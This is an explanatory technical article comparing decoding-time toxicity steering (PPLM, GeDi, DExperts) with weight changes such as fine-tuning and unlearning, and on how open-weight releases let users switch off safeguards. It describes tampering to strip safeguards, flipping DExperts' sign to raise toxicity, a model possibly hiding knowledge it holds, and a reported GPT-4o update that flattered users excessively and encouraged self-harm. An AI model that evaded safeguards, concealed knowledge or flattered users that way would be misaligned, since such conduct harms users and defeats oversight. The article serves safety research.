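# Steering a language model's output versus removing harm from its weights, when the weights are public

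## What is the difference between steering output and changing weights?

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chat assistants, autocomplete and coding tools all run on such models. The function contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Much of that text comes from the web, so a trained model can produce insults and threats, and it may hold technical information that would help someone build a weapon.

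A developer can try to prevent harmful output by changing either the program that picks words from the model's probabilities or the model's weights. The first method makes the program avoid certain words and leaves the model unchanged. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can bypass this method by using a different program to pick the words.

### From text to logits to a chosen token

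Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$, then

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

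where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is a" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives "teacher" a logit of 2, "moron" a logit of 1 and "plumber" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

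Decoding turns these probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "teacher". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "moron" comes up about one time in four. A temperature setting divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "moron" drops to 11.7%. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set whose probabilities reach a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, top-p keeps "teacher" and "moron", which together have 91%, and discards "plumber". *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature "does not change what the model knows", and neither do the other settings.

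A decoding program can also target a single token. If it subtracts 3 from the logit of "moron" before the softmax, the probability of that word falls from 24.5% to 1.6%, while "teacher" rises to 86.7% and "plumber" to 11.7%. This is a simple example of decoding-time control. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, the best-known methods from 2019 to 2021, calculate at each step which tokens to make less likely and by how much.

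### A file, and a program that reads it

A model's weights are stored in a file, and a separate program does the decoding. In Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the documentation for a widely used software library, one line of code loads the weights and a second calls `generate()`, the function that does the decoding. The user sets the temperature and other options in that call. One option is a "logits processor", a piece of code that alters the scores before the program picks a token. According to the documentation, modifying the decoding strategy "does not change the values of any trainable parameters", meaning the weights. A developer can save preferred decoding settings alongside the weights, but a user can override them in the call.

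So the "subtract 3" in the example applies only to the call that includes it. Someone who copies the weights file and runs it with an ordinary decoding program gets "moron" 24.5% of the time again.

Developers can change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The training program measures how far the model's predictions are from the wanted ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeats this many times, and saves a new file. If a developer fine-tuned the example model against insults, the logit of "moron" might fall from 1 to −2. Its probability would then be 1.6%, the same as with the steered decoder. The two safeguards would be indistinguishable from the output alone, but a person with the file could tell them apart, because the fine-tuned weights produce the lower score themselves and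 every decoding program starts from that score.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) sorted existing detoxification methods into "data-based" ones, which train the model further, and "decoding-based" ones, which leave its parameters unchanged. Some decoding-based methods, including PPLM, alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits. Activations exist only while the model is running, so changing them leaves the weights file unchanged.

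Unlearning, by contrast, changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if its developer had retrained it from scratch without the unwanted data, called the forget set. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive to do even for comparison, so the practical goal is looser: the model should lose what is in the forget set and keep everything else. Data filtering avoids the problem by leaving the harmful material out before training begins. The survey also lists "inference-time unlearning", which adjusts inputs or outputs without changing any parameters. Despite its name, this is a safeguard outside the weights, so a copy of the weights does not include it.

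### Two kinds of harm and how researchers measure them

Toxicity is a manner of writing, so the same opinion of a neighbour can be written as an insult or as a polite complaint. Hazardous knowledge is information, which a model can convey politely, so a decoder that suppresses slurs won't stop the model from clearly explaining how to reconstruct a virus. The two also seem to respond differently to changes in training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from recent studies that filtering an entire scientific domain out of the training data can build a durable safeguard into a model, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not.

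The standard test for toxicity comes from Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half became a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. A model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scores every continuation between 0 and 1. Two figures summarise the scores:

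- Expected maximum toxicity: take the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48, meaning that about half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, did no better, at 0.52 and 0.50. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was almost 0.9 for both models.

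Both figures measure the worst case, and both rise with the number of tries. In the three-token example, a decoder that draws "moron" 24.5% of the time has a 99.9% chance of producing it at least once in 25 draws. The steered decoder, which draws it 1.6% of the time, has a 33% chance. Steering makes the word about fifteen times less likely on each draw, but only about three times less likely to appear at least once in 25 draws. When Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 without a prompt, the expected maximum rose from 0.44 over 25 generations to 0.65 over 100.

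The classifier, Perspective, is a weaker point. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it as a free service in 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic when it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Gehman and colleagues checked the classifier by hand on 100 GPT-2 texts and agreed with it on 80%. They also warned that it relies on swearwords and slurs, and overrates the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity. They treated its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text.

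Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers used the same prompts, so comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to fix the problem by rescoring old outputs.

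The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry and introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its questions are multiple choice with four options. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so the test involves no sampling and no free text to judge. Random guessing scores 25%. On a March 2024 version with 4,157 questions, Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%.

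The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing on the biology questions would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of attempts, so a model that scores 30% on them probably still has some of the knowledge they test.

The public questions are a proxy because a list of questions about the most dangerous details would itself be dangerous. The specialists instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Li and colleagues also had 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B did about as well on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track the more dangerous knowledge, at least in biology.

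Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They acknowledge, however, that a model can contain more knowledge than its answers reveal; it may, for instance, have learned only to withhold the answer. A model that unlearning has ruined will also score 25%, so researchers report WMDP together with a test of general knowledge, commonly MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

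### Who is using the model

A hosted model is one that users reach only through the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights, runs the decoding program, and sends back text. Some hosts provide more than text. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a version of GPT-3 from outside using the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which OpenAI's service provided. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model on the host's machines. This gives customers some of the control they would have with public weights, but the host can still watch what they do and refuse. A host can also undo an update. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

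An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases leave out the training data and the training code. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary models.

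Some people who download a model run it exactly as released, which requires no bad intentions or special skill, only a few lines copied from the documentation. They get any changes the developer made to the weights, but they may run the model without decoding-time control, because the user has to add it. Casper and colleagues consider input and output filters well worth releasing alongside a model, but trivial for a user to disable.

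Other people change the model they downloaded, either by fine-tuning it on data they choose or by editing its weights or activations directly. Doing this to undo a safeguard is called tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, there are already thousands of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make tampering burdensome. Fine-tuning and running the largest models already takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But if one such actor publishes the altered model, everyone else can simply run it. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data for an ordinary purpose.

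A guarantee about a safeguard therefore has to specify which users it holds against. The steered decoder produces "moron" 1.6% of the time for everyone who samples from a hosted model with that prompt, because only the host can run the file. Someone who downloads the same weights can run them without the steering, and the figure is then 24.5%. If the developer had lowered the figure by fine-tuning, the downloader would also get 1.6%, and the open question would be how much further training it takes to bring the old figure back. Li and colleagues state that their WMDP accuracy measurements assume an adversary who reaches the model through a developer's interface and sees its tokens and logits, but never its internal activations. A score near 25% is evidence that the safeguard holds against that adversary, but someone who has the file can train the model further and may raise the score.

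## How do PPLM, GeDi and DExperts make text less toxic?

A fixed penalty, such as subtracting 3 from the logit of "moron", only helps with words chosen in advance, and it is the same in an insult and in a dictionary entry. Between 2019 and 2021, three teams built decoding programs that use the text so far to calculate a new adjustment for every token. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) came mainly from Uber's AI laboratory, GeDi (Generative Discriminator) from Salesforce Research, and DExperts (Decoding-time Experts) from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. All three teams experimented mainly on versions of GPT-2, which had at most 1.5 billion weights and only continued a given text.

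PPLM and GeDi both start from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is a piece of text and $a$ is an attribute such as "non-toxic", then

$$P(x \mid a) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x)$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program multiplies the two numbers for each candidate and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The base model supplies $P(x)$, and a classifier can estimate $P(a \mid x)$, the probability that a given text has the attribute. Training a classifier takes far less data and computing power than training a language model. DExperts uses a pair of small language models instead of a classifier, but it also multiplies each token's probability by a factor.

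Suppose the prompt is "You are such a" and the vocabulary has three tokens. The base model gives "moron" a probability of 0.5, "darling" 0.3 and "star" 0.2.

### PPLM: shifting the model's activations

PPLM, the earliest of the three methods, changes GPT-2's internal computations while the model runs. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network made of layers. Each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the network compares the current position with the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to use. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, chose to alter these keys and values because earlier text affects later predictions only through them.

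For each new token, the PPLM program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far. A small classifier estimates from the activations how likely the text is to have the attribute.
2. It computes a gradient, which gives, for every number in the stored keys and values, how much the classifier's estimate would change if that number rose slightly.
3. It shifts the keys and values a little in the direction that raises the estimate. If the attribute is toxicity, it goes the opposite way. It repeats the first three steps, between 3 and 10 times in all.
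4. It runs the model again with the shifted keys and values, which gives new probabilities, and draws a token from them.

If $H$ stands for the stored keys and values and $\Delta H$ for the total shift, which starts at zero, then each repetition of step 3 is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

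Here $\nabla$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size, which acts as the control strength. The denominator is the length of the gradient raised to a power $\gamma$. Dathathri and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ for detoxification, so the steps have the same length whether the gradient is steep or shallow.

Like fine-tuning, PPLM uses gradients, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Its classifier is a single layer with about 1,000 weights per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that it steered. To steer towards a topic such as science or politics, PPLM can replace the classifier with a list of about 20 to 200 words, which needs no training.

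Without safeguards, this procedure soon produces nonsense, because some strange activations score well on the classifier but don't correspond to any sensible text. PPLM has two safeguards. One is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The program includes the divergence between the shifted and original next-token probabilities in the gradient calculation, with a weight of 0.01, so each step also pulls the predictions back towards the base model.

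The other protection is a blend of the two distributions just before sampling. If $p$ is the original distribution and $\tilde p$ the shifted one, the program samples from

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\; \tilde p^{\,g}\; p^{\,1-g}$$

where $\beta$ rescales the result to add up to 1 and $g$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. In the three-token example, suppose the shifted keys and values give "moron" 0.1, "darling" 0.5 and "star" 0.4. With $g = 0.9$, the blend gives 0.12, 0.49 and 0.39. The base model's preference for "moron" gets back a little of its influence.

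These protections did not fully preserve the quality of the text. When Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to steer the sentiment of GPT-2's output, human raters found the intended sentiment in 39.6% of single samples, up from 19.3%, but average fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Generating several steered samples and keeping the one the classifier scored best raised these figures to 73.7% and 3.29. The detoxification experiment used single samples, without this selection.

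For that experiment, they trained the classifier on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, and asked four volunteers to label the output as toxic or not. Ten of the prompts were "adversarial triggers", strings of near-gibberish that an automatic search had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. With these, 318 of 500 samples from unsteered GPT-2 were toxic (63.6%), compared with 23 of 500 with PPLM (4.6%). The other three prompts were single words naming ethnic or religious groups. For these, the number of toxic samples out of 50 went from 5 to 3, from 6 to 2 and from 4 to 5, and none of the changes was statistically significant. PPLM clearly reduced the toxic output caused by the triggers, but the experiment was too small to show whether it helped with ordinary prompts, where toxic output was already much rarer.

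### GeDi: scoring every candidate with Bayes' rule

A classifier could score each candidate for the next token by running on the text with that candidate added, but with GPT-2's vocabulary this would take about 50,000 runs for each token generated. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2020) gets all the scores from two runs of a small language model.

The small model is class-conditional, which means that its training texts carried labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and its predictions depend on the label placed at the start. The program runs it on the text so far twice in parallel, once with each label. Each run yields a probability for every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a classification. In its basic form, with $c$ for the wanted label and $x_{1:t}$ for the text including the candidate token,

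$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t} P_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the small model and $c'$ runs over both labels. The formula compares how well the non-toxic and the toxic label account for the same words.

In the example, suppose the small model gives "moron", "darling" and "star" probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 under the non-toxic label, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under the toxic one. Suppose both labels are equally likely given the preceding text. The probability that the text is non-toxic is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 with "moron" and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67 with "darling" or "star". Multiplying these by the base probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives "moron" 0.27, "darling" 0.44 and "star" 0.29.

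That is as far as Bayes' rule goes, and "moron" would still come up about one time in four. GeDi therefore raises the classification probability to a power $\omega$:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The recommended setting for detoxification was $\omega = 30$. In the example, this reduces the probability of "moron" to below one in a trillion and gives "darling" and "star" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An exponent this large also magnifies small differences. If two tokens have classification probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the second token's probability falls by a factor of 34 relative to the first's, although both are probably harmless.

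A filter then removes the worst tokens. It ranks the tokens by their classification probability and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a set share of the reweighted distribution. It also keeps every token above a fixed threshold, so clearly harmless words stay available.

In *GeDi*'s detoxification test, the average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17 with steering, and the linguistic quality rating rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44.

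Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, applied Bayes' rule with a real classifier, and limited the number of runs by scoring only the 200 tokens that the base model considered most likely. PPLM's classifier evaluates the text only as far as the next token, whereas FUDGE's predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein trained theirs on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the full text.

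This lets the program choose words that suit a goal several words away. In one test, it received the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a rhyming second line in iambic pentameter. When the line had to rhyme with "fear", the program could have added "clear" after seven syllables, but it added "pretty" first so that "clear" would fall on the tenth. FUDGE met all the formal requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. Yang and Klein also tested control of topic and of formality in translation, but not toxicity. They noted that their method cannot fully guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute.

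### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

Liu and colleagues dropped the classification step. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, the expert, and another on toxic comments, the anti-expert. At each step, all three models process the same text. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

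where $\alpha$ is the control strength. In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

DExperts raises a token's score if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and lowers the score if the expert gives it a lower one. If the two probabilities are equal, the score stays the same.

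The numbers from the GeDi example can show the difference between the two methods. Let the expert give "moron", "darling" and "star" probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the anti-expert 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, the value that Liu and colleagues used for detoxification:

| Token | Base | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Ratio squared | Base × ratio squared | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
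| moron | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.03 |
| darling | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| star | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.39 |

The probability of "moron" falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. With $\alpha = 1$ it would fall to 0.14. With $\alpha = 0$ every ratio becomes 1, so the probabilities stay at their base values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

DExperts needs the expert because the anti-expert learned to imitate online comments in general as well as toxic ones. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits alone would also push the text away from everything else typical of comments. The expert learned from comments of the same kind, so this shared part mostly cancels out in $z^+ - z^-$ and what remains is mainly the toxicity.

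Liu and colleagues also tried a version without a separate expert, in which the base model takes its place:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1 + \alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^-\big)$$

This version needs no examples of non-toxic text. In the three-token example it gives "moron" 0.28, "darling" 0.55 and "star" 0.16, so it steers less sharply. It also lowers "star" relative to "darling", even though the anti-expert scores both words the same. This happens because the base model's scores now count three times.

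Ratios between two small probabilities are unreliable, so they can make a rare token far too likely. Suppose the base model gives an irrelevant token a probability of one in a million, and the expert happens to give it 1,000 times the probability that the anti-expert does. Squaring the ratio gives a million, so the token would end up with a weight of 1, almost as much as "darling". DExperts prevents this by first applying top-p sampling to the base model, with a threshold of 90%. The expert and anti-expert can then reorder the remaining tokens but can't bring back any others.

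The training data came from another Jigsaw competition, in which several people had rated each comment. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and as non-toxic if none did, which gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They trained experts and anti-experts in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million weights.

### How much less toxic was the text?

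Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same base model, GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. They drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and followed its standard procedure. For PPLM they used only 1,000 prompts, because it was so slow. They also tested a method that changes the weights, in which they trained GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages (about 150,000 documents).

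They measured fluency by perplexity, which reflects how well a reference model, here the larger GPT-2 XL, predicts the text. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually indicate more natural text. The toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, and the last column gives the time to generate one continuation.

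| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 | 0.186 |
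| DExperts, medium | 0.125 | 0.307 | 32.5 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.334 |

DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters, and its two larger versions raised perplexity no more than PPLM did. The smallest experts removed as much toxicity as the largest, though the text was less fluent, so a model with 124 million weights could steer one six times its size. The version without an expert produced less varied text with higher perplexity. GeDi and DExperts both reduced toxicity much more than further training did, so at the time there was a good case for not changing the weights.

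The non-toxic expert did poorly when it generated text by itself, with a toxicity probability of 0.464 and a perplexity of 40.6. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models.

GeDi's perplexity looks bad compared with the good quality ratings in its own paper. A repetition penalty, which makes words that have already appeared less likely, may explain part of the gap. The GeDi run used one and the PPLM run did not. The penalty tends to make text less predictable, but not necessarily worse. GeDi's large exponent probably contributes too, since it removes many natural words along with the toxic ones.

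PPLM's result is harder to explain. The toxicity probability was 0.518 with PPLM and 0.520 without it, which means no effect, and with 1,000 prompts the margin of error is about 3 points. Yet a year earlier, Gehman and colleagues had found that PPLM lowered the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.17 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.49 on toxic ones, the best result of any method they tried. Part of the difference is that they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, against 25 for everything else, which lowers the figure. But this can't account for all of it. If 17% of prompts lead to a toxic continuation within 10 tries, at most about 37% can be expected to do so within 25, still well below 48%.

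The remaining difference probably comes from the set-up. Gehman and colleagues used the toxicity classifier that PPLM's developers had released. Liu and colleagues used a larger base model, so they had to train a new classifier, and they tuned PPLM's step size and number of steps on just 20 prompts. PPLM may be sensitive to such choices. It seems safer to conclude that PPLM could work well but was hard to set up than to conclude that it had no effect.

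Gehman and colleagues also tested two much simpler decoding methods. The first banned a list of swearwords and slurs, which lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. The second gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty based on how strongly it was associated with toxic text, which lowered the probability to 0.39. PPLM, GeDi and DExperts mainly added the ability to take context into account, which both of these methods lack.

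An automatic judge has biases, so Liu and colleagues also asked people. Three paid raters compared each of 960 pairs of continuations, drawn from 120 prompts. Each pair had one continuation from DExperts and one from another method, and the raters chose the less toxic, the more fluent and the more relevant. They picked DExperts as less toxic more often than every alternative. They judged it less toxic than plain GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. This advantage is much smaller than the table suggests, but the table measures whether any of 25 continuations is toxic. The raters compared single continuations, and on non-toxic prompts both were probably harmless most of the time.

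DExperts also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3 hosted by OpenAI. When Liu and colleagues steered it with their GPT-2 experts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. In another experiment, they trained the expert and anti-expert on only 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments. After about three minutes of fine-tuning, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. A website could therefore quickly train an anti-expert to match its own definition of abuse.

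Later work gave more modest results. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts on mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, in English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. DExperts reduced the expected maximum toxicity by 28% on average, from 0.37 to 0.27, ranging from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian. Another method, Goodtriever, reduced it by 38% using the same formula. Goodtriever replaces the expert and anti-expert with two collections of text, one non-toxic and one toxic. It looks up similar passages in each and derives $z^+$ and $z^-$ from the words that follow them. Pozzobon and colleagues had only a few thousand toxic comments per language and deliberately limited the English data to match, so DExperts was at a disadvantage compared with the original experiments.

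### What the methods cost and what access they need

PPLM was slow because it runs the model forwards and backwards up to ten times for every token. *GeDi* reports that GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi (about 60% longer) and 3.116 with PPLM (52 times as long). Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large took 270 times as long with PPLM as without it. At 25 seconds per continuation, their reduced test of 1,000 prompts would take one graphics processor about a week if it generated the texts one after another, and the full test would take more than two months.

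DExperts takes much less computation than that, but it needs two extra models in memory and has to run both for every token. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this overhead in *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens*, using an expert and anti-expert of the same size as the base model. DExperts needed 3.05 times the memory and 2.97 times the time of the base model alone, and the version without an expert needed about twice the base model's memory and time. The overhead matters little for GPT-2, but it would triple the computing bill for a service with millions of users. Smaller experts reduce it, as the table shows.

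Yuan and colleagues proposed Otter, which uses less memory and time than running DExperts' extra models. They added new weights alongside the original ones in every layer of the base model, so that a single run produces both the original logits and the signals that DExperts gets from its extra models. On the same 10,000 prompts, Otter had a toxicity probability of 0.119 and a perplexity of 38.6, and it used 1.27 times the memory and 1.03 times the time of plain GPT-2. The original logits are unchanged and still available to the program.

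The methods also differ in the access they require. PPLM must read and change the model's activations and compute gradients through its layers. Only someone who runs the model can do that, so customers of a hosted model can't use PPLM. GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts need only the probabilities of the next token, so a customer can apply them to a hosted model if the host reveals enough of those probabilities. But the helper models must divide text into the same tokens as the base model, because the program combines their scores token by token. The GPT-3 experiment was possible because GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary.

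### Control strength: high, zero and negative

A single number sets the control strength in each of these methods: the step size in PPLM, the exponent $\omega$ in GeDi and $\alpha$ in DExperts. Raising it strengthens control but, beyond some point, makes the text worse. Dathathri and colleagues showed this by steering GPT-2 toward a list of science words from the prompt "The potato". At their usual step size of 0.01, GPT-2 wrote about researchers and health. At 0.05, it wrote one sensible sentence and then repeated the word "experiment" until it reached the length limit. At 0.1, the repetition began in the first sentence. With DExperts, Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and fluency for values of $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.2, and chose 2.0 as a compromise.

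PPLM, DExperts and GeDi all stop steering the model when their strength is set to zero. Dathathri and colleagues presented this as an advantage of PPLM, because a strength of 0 "fully recovers the original model", so users can always return to its full fluency. In DExperts, only $\mathrm{softmax}(z)$ remains. GeDi's reweighting factors all become 1, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. This is convenient for a developer who wants to experiment with a model, but anyone who downloads the model can also turn the steering off.

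$\alpha$ can also be negative. With $\alpha = -2$ in the three-token example, DExperts raises the probability of "moron" from 0.5 to 0.97. Liu and colleagues used both signs in their sentiment experiments, with one model trained on positive film reviews and one on negative ones. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively half the time, they got 94% positive continuations with $\alpha = 3.2$ and 4% with $\alpha = -3.2$.

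Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that nearly the same mechanism they used to make language less toxic could make it more toxic, but thought that their work would do more good than harm. Liu and colleagues wrote that any controllable detoxification method carries a risk of dual use, such as automatically producing extremist texts. Misusing DExperts wouldn't even require a change of sign, because the anti-expert is a model that writes toxic comments. The largest anti-expert took 97 minutes to train on a single graphics processor.

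## What can decoding-time control guarantee on a hosted model?

On a hosted model the developer sets the control strength, and users can't turn it off. A developer in this position can make three kinds of promise:

- A hard promise rules something out: this token will never appear.
- A distributional promise is about the probabilities the program draws from: they are the best possible compromise between a reward, such as safety, and closeness to the base model.
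- A statistical promise limits a rate: at most one response in a thousand, say, will be harmful.

A decoding program can guarantee that a model never outputs a given token. If the program sets the token's logit to minus infinity, the softmax gives it a probability of 0, whatever the prompt and however many samples are drawn. But harmful text need not contain any particular token, which is why the word ban that Gehman and colleagues tried achieved so little. To guarantee something about meaning, the program needs a scorer, which is a classifier or other model that takes a text and returns a number for how harmful it is. The guarantee then applies to that number, so it limits actual harm only to the extent that the scorer measures harm accurately.

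### The best compromise between reward and closeness

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a scorer that, like FUDGE's classifier, predicts how the finished text will turn out. It estimates the text's value, which is the reward the finished response would get on average if the base model wrote the rest. If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the value is the probability that the response will turn out safe. Let $\pi(y)$ be the base model's probability for the next token $y$, and $V(y)$ the value of the text once $y$ is added. The program draws from

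$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\, e^{\lambda V(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_u \pi(u)\, e^{\lambda V(u)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the control strength. As Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, this is the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,V(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the expected value and the second is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Rearranging the expression gives $\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)\big)$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, $q = \pi_\lambda$ maximizes the expression.

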